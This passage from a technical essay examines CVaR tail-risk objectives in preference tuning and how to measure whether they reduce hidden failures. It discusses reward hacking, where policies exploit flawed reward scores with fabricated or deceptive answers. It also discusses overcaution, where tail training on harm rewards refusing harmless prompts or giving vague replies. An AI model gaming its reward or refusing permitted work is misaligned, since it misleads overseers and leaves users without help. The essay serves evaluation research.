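In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) argue that neither a VaR limit nor an expected-shortfall limit restrains traders who avoid risk when they are making money but seek it when they are losing. A trader whose personal losses are capped may behave this way.

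Here is an invented trade that shows why. A crash has a 0.1% chance, and insurance against it costs 2.5 cents per dollar of cover. A trader sells $1,000 of cover for $25, which earns $25 if there is no crash and loses $975 if there is. The average over the worst 5% of outcomes is

$$\frac{0.001 \times (-975) + 0.049 \times 25}{0.05} = 5$$

This is positive, so the trade passes a limit that requires a non-negative CVaR. A trade a million times larger also passes, because CVaR scales in proportion to the size of the trade. A trader whose losses are capped gains from each increase, while the crash would ruin the bank. The trade passes because the insurance price is 25 times the crash probability, and CVaR at the 5% level can multiply that probability by at most 20.

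*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends this to other coherent measures, identifies positive homogeneity as the key fault, and recommends convex measures instead. Armstrong and Brigo show that limits based on a concave utility function also work in reasonable markets, because large losses count more than proportionally. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes keeping VaR or expected shortfall but applying the limit throughout trading, not just at the start.

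### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The closest parallel in preference tuning is a policy that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the risk of harm. Suppose harm costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, and the average cost over the worst 5% of responses (the CVaR at the 5% level) must be at most 0. A policy with a cost of 10 on 1% of responses and −2.5 on the rest would pass, because $(0.01 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 2.5)/0.05 = 0$. As in the insurance trade, good outcomes within the tail offset the high costs. Counting every negative cost as zero would raise the CVaR to 2, and the policy would fail.

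RA-RLHF is less like a trader facing a risk limit because it optimizes CVaR directly instead of pursuing another goal with CVaR as a constraint. Its policy therefore gains nothing from making the measured tail worse. A language model also can't scale up a response a million times, and bounded scores and the KL penalty both restrict which distributions it can reach.

The finance results differ from the hard-prompt example mainly in the cause of the failure. In the finance results, the limits fail even though everyone is assumed to know the possible losses and their probabilities, and a better risk measure might fix this. In the hard-prompt example, the policy exploits an incorrect score, which no risk measure fixes. Basak and Shapiro's result is therefore a reason to distrust VaR limits on harm, but it is not evidence that CVaR training produces deceptive answers.

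### No direct test found

A literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that trains a language model on lower-tail CVaR and tracks a separate measure of true reward, so the claim that such training moves reward hacking into the tail is still a conjecture. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

Experiments of this kind already exist for average-reward training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tracks reward model scores and final-answer accuracy in mathematics. With the standard reward models it tested, accuracy fell to varying degrees during training. Adding a CVaR-trained policy to such an experiment would show whether the fall is larger on the prompts with the lowest scores.

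None of the studies of tail objectives fully tests whether reward hacking moves into the tail. Liu and colleagues used a separate judge, but had no average-trained policy for comparison. The RVPO and multi-reward experiments compared worst-case training with training on averages, but took the worst case over criteria, not over outcomes. RA-RLHF's self-contradictory film review fits the conjecture, but it is only one continuation from a small model.

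CVaR could also help, because it multiplies the incentive for real improvements as well as for deception. Suppose that on some hard prompts the alternative that scores 0.9 is a correct answer with a true reward of 0.9, and the penalty is again 2. Average-reward training would reject it, while CVaR training with the penalty outside the CVaR term would accept it and gain 0.7 in true reward. Each deceptive alternative it accepts loses 5.2. With these numbers, CVaR training does more good than harm only if fewer than about 12% of the alternatives it accepts are deceptive.

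## Measuring whether hidden failures have fallen

To find out whether a tail objective worked, developers need a comparison policy trained on the average reward, with the same starting model, the same prompts and about the same KL divergence. Without one, they can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of more training.

### Fixing the tail and the groups in advance

Before training, developers should write down the risk level, the outcomes they will rank to define the tail, the list of groups, the judge and the number of samples. If they choose these after seeing the results, they may find an apparent improvement by chance. For example, five risk levels and four kinds of tail give 20 possible comparisons. If the two policies were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about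 64%. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

The judge's scores, not the training reward, should determine which responses belong to the tail. Otherwise, a fabrication that the reward model scores highly will be missing from the tail in evaluation, just as it was in training.

### A judge that training never used

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find low-reward responses and then makes those responses less likely. The evaluation was careful, testing a small model on 10,000 held-out prompts with five responses to each, ten training runs and bootstrapped confidence intervals. RePULSe improved the trade-off between average return and low-reward responses. But the evaluation had no independent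 judge. It counted a response as bad if the training reward model scored it below −5, so it could not detect failures that the reward model misses. RA-RLHF's evaluation had the same limitation.

A toy experiment in the same paper did use an outside measure. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on the prompt "This man is a", limited it to two more tokens and calculated the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. RePULSe reduced this probability much further than standard reinforcement learning did, with nearly the same average reward.

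For longer responses, the judge could be a model trained on different data, a group of people or, for some tasks, a program. Developers can test it by planting known failures among the responses. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses. If 0.1% of responses fail, the judge flags 0.58% of them all, and only about one flag in seven is correct. Halving the failure rate would lower the flagged rate only to 0.54%, so people need to check the flagged responses before anyone compares the two policies.

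### How many samples a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 responses without a failure. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need about 4,700 responses. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs about 3,750 responses with no failure detected.

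The trials also have to be independent. If each prompt either always produces a failure or never does, ten responses to each of 300 prompts count as only 300 trials, not 3,000, and the limit is 1%.

The same formula can be used to estimate how common failures are among responses that the reward model scores highly. If people read 300 randomly chosen responses from the top tenth by reward and find no fabrications, probably fewer than 1% of the responses in that tenth contain any.

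Showing that a rate has halved takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 4,700 responses from each policy. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the developer needs about 47,000 from each.

An estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ from 5,000 responses averages only the worst 50. Suppose that one response in a million causes a loss of 1,000, while ordinary losses are small. This failure adds $10^{-6} \times 1{,}000 / 0.01 = 0.1$ to the true CVaR. A sample of 5,000 has a 99.5% chance of missing it. If the sample includes one such failure, the estimate jumps by about 20, because one of the 50 tail responses has a loss of 1,000. Over 100 million uses, the failure would occur about 100 times. Developers who worry about such failures need a separate limit on how often they occur, because such failures barely raise the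 true CVaR.

### Confidence bounds for quantiles and CVaR

Counting responses gives a confidence interval for any quantile of a continuous loss distribution. In samples of 5,000 independent responses, an average of 50 have losses above the true 99th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 7. The 95% confidence interval for that percentile therefore runs from about the 64th highest loss to the 36th highest.

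CVaR is harder to measure because it depends on how large the highest losses are. A failure too rare to appear in the sample could raise CVaR by any amount if its loss had no limit. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) requires a known maximum loss for its upper bound. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) allows unlimited losses but assumes that their probability falls fast enough as they get larger. Developers rarely know whether that assumption holds for failures they haven't seen.

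Developers can estimate the ordinary sampling error with a simple formula from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. If $L$ is the loss and $q$ the threshold of the worst $\alpha$, the standard error of CVaR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}\;\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(L, q)\big)$$

Suppose the worst 1% of losses exceed the threshold by an exponentially distributed amount that averages 0.1. With 5,000 responses, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is 0.020. Treating the 50 tail responses as an ordinary sample would give 0.014, which is too low because it ignores uncertainty about the threshold. The formula that gives 0.020 is reliable only for large samples, and its result doesn't include the risk from kinds of failure that never appeared in the sample.

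The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a guarantee for finite samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed share of losses below any value differs from the true share by at most

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence with 5,000 responses, $\epsilon$ is 1.9 percentage points. Because this is larger than 1%, the upper bound on the average loss of the worst 1% of responses is the maximum possible loss. A bound below that maximum requires more than 18,400 responses. The Berk-Jones method, which Chen and colleagues also test, gives tighter bounds for extreme quantiles.

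*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) cites earlier results for bounded losses in which the error in estimating CVaR shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $\alpha n$ is the number of tail responses. Its own bound is tighter when CVaR is small, so a safer policy needs fewer samples for the same precision.

CVaR at a single risk level can also fall while the most extreme losses rise. Suppose that every response in the worst 1% originally has a loss of 10. After training, nine-tenths of that tail has a loss of 5 and the other tenth has a loss of 50. CVaR falls from 10 to 9.5, although the loss on the worst 0.1% of responses has risen fivefold. Developers should therefore plot the loss quantiles from before and after training together, report CVaR at several risk levels and read the worst responses.

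### Conformal tail-risk control

Chen and colleagues use such bounds to choose a filter for a finished model. The filter rejects any response whose automatic harm score is at or above a cut-off, and people's ratings determine where the cut-off should be. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each calibration prompt and collect people's ratings of their harm.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the responses with automatic scores below it and record the worst human rating among them.
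3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
4. Starting from the strictest cut-off, relax it until the bound would exceed the target, and keep the last cut-off that met it.

In use, the system keeps sampling until a response passes the filter. Relaxing the cut-off can add passing responses but never removes any, so the measured risk cannot fall. The developer can therefore search over cut-offs without losing the confidence guarantee.

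The guarantee holds even if the automatic score is inaccurate, because the developer sets the cut-off using the ratings. The score could therefore be the training reward, even a badly hacked one. However, a filter with a poor score rejects many good responses along with the bad ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to test it. Their main method, which uses the standard error above, and the versions based on the DKW and Berk-Jones bounds all kept CVaR within its target. The main method was the least conservative and needed the fewest samples per prompt. Fewer samples were needed when the automatic score agreed better with the ratings.

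However, the "human" ratings came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and the automatic scores came from versions of it that the team had retrained on biased data, so the experiment didn't test how the method performs with real annotators. It also didn't test rare failures, since the smallest tail was the worst 10%. The main method's guarantee holds only as the number of prompts grows, while the two more conservative versions also have guarantees for finite samples. All three assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

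### Refusals and helpfulness

In Chen and colleagues' framework, declining to answer counts as zero harm, so a system that refuses everything meets any target. Tail training on harm can also reward refusal. Suppose the share of prompts with a harmful answer falls from 2% to 1%, but the policy now refuses half of all prompts. Among the prompts it answers, the failure rate is still 2%.

Developers should report failures per prompt and per answer, along with the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. A refusal may itself be one of the worst outcomes for someone who urgently needs medical information. A second judge should rate how useful the answers are, because a policy can also avoid harm by giving vague replies that don't count as refusals.

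### Prompts and groups left out of training

A policy may improve only on the kinds of prompt it trained on. To check this, developers can leave a whole topic, language or type of request out of training, then compare the policy's improvement there with its improvement on the kinds it trained on. They can also reword the test prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but an estimated 19% chance for one rewrite of that question.

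The results for listed groups need a correction, because the worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is. If 20 groups with 100 test prompts each all have a true failure rate of 10%, each group's observed rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal variables averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst group's observed failure rate will average about 16%.

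This can also create an apparent improvement. If a developer picks the worst group before training and retests it afterwards on new prompts, its measured failure rate will fall from about 16% to 10% on average, even if training changed nothing. Small groups have the noisiest rates, so they are the most likely to appear worst by chance.

One correction is to split the test prompts in half, pick the worst group on the first half and measure its failure rate on the second. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, though another group may actually be worse. To check whether the groups really differ, the developer can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the worst shuffled group has a failure rate at least as high as that of the worst real group.

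Another correction moves each group's rate towards the overall mean. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and sampling error alone would give 3, the variance of the true rates is about $16 - 9 = 7$. Each group's estimate then keeps $7/16$, or 44%, of the observed distance from the mean. With a mean of 10%, the estimate for a group observed at 18% becomes 13.5%. This reduces error on average, but it can understate the failure rate of a small group that really is much worse.

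Developers who make a safety claim about every group need upper limits on the failure rates that hold for all groups at once. If 20 groups each have 150 independent trials and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.1% for the pooled failure rate but 2% for any one group. Each group's limit has to rise to about 4% for all 20 to hold together with 95% confidence.

### Failures too rare to sample

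Some failures are so rare that even repeated testing of one prompt seldom produces them. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When the models chose the most likely next token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of the responses counted as harmful may be false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

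To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled from this version, then used importance weights to correct for its higher rate of harmful responses. They could also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the importance weights from compounding over a long response. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and an error by the judge still counts as a failure.

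*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of rare, severe behaviour from a model's responses alone. It finds the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, searches near them for worse ones and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and half of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.5$, or 1 in 2,000. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length in 12 models and repetition in ten of them, with as few as 200 evaluations. Because another model's token embeddings determine the prompt distribution, the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate failure rates among real users.

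Extreme-value theory instead extrapolates from the highest observed risks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces a bad response. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with scores above $\psi$. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, $-(\log n + b)/a$. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test prompts and a slope of −2:

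| Share of prompts | $-\log p$ | Chance of a bad response, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21.8 | 0.0000000003 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.7 | 0.50 |

None of the test prompts is likely to produce a bad response, but the forecast suggests that some prompt in wider use will produce one about half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which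 takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from real users. In that test, the risk was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They show that the forecast is too low when the tail is heavier than the line implies, or when later prompts include a dangerous kind too rare to appear in the test set.

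Tail training could make the second problem worse. If it removes the failures that occurred in training but leaves a rarer kind untouched, the highest test scores will fall without reflecting the failures that remain. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one is a good reason to look for the dangerous prompts.

### Telling a real gain from a hacked one

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make such forecasts more accurate, and checked one result with a measure that training hadn't used. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the training score depended only on the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token,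 and in none after training.

Developers can run a similar check throughout preference tuning by comparing how the training reward and an independent judge score the tail. Both scores need a common scale, for example by shifting and scaling each so that the starting policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tail gap at a checkpoint is then

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{training reward}) - \Delta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{judge})$$

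where $\Delta$ is the change since the start and higher scores are better. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example, $\alpha = 0.05$ | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of training reward | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| CVaR of judge's score | −2.1 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Tail gap | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Mean of judge's score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 3% | 4% | 4% |

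By step 200, most of the gain in the training reward also appears in the judge's scores. Between steps 200 and 400, the training reward rises by another 0.6, while the judge's CVaR falls by 0.6, to below its starting value. The judge's mean still rises, so anyone checking only the mean would miss this fall. With 5,000 independent responses and roughly normal scores, each CVaR has a standard error of about 0.035, so the fall is too large to be sampling noise.

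The gap can grow without hacking. If the judge's CVaR rises more slowly than the reward's, the judge may be less sensitive to the improvement. To find the cause, developers can read the responses to prompts where the reward rose most and the judge's score fell most. They should also have people rate some responses that the reward model and the judge both score highly, because the gap stays small when both make the same mistake.

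The same measurement would test the conjecture that CVaR training moves reward hacking into the tail. If it does, the gap should grow more under CVaR training than under average-reward training at the same KL divergence, and the judge's CVaR should be lower.

A developer who saw this table would probably release the policy from step 200. But choosing a checkpoint by the judge's scores favours one that the judge happens to overrate, so the final evaluation needs new prompts and, if possible, a different judge.
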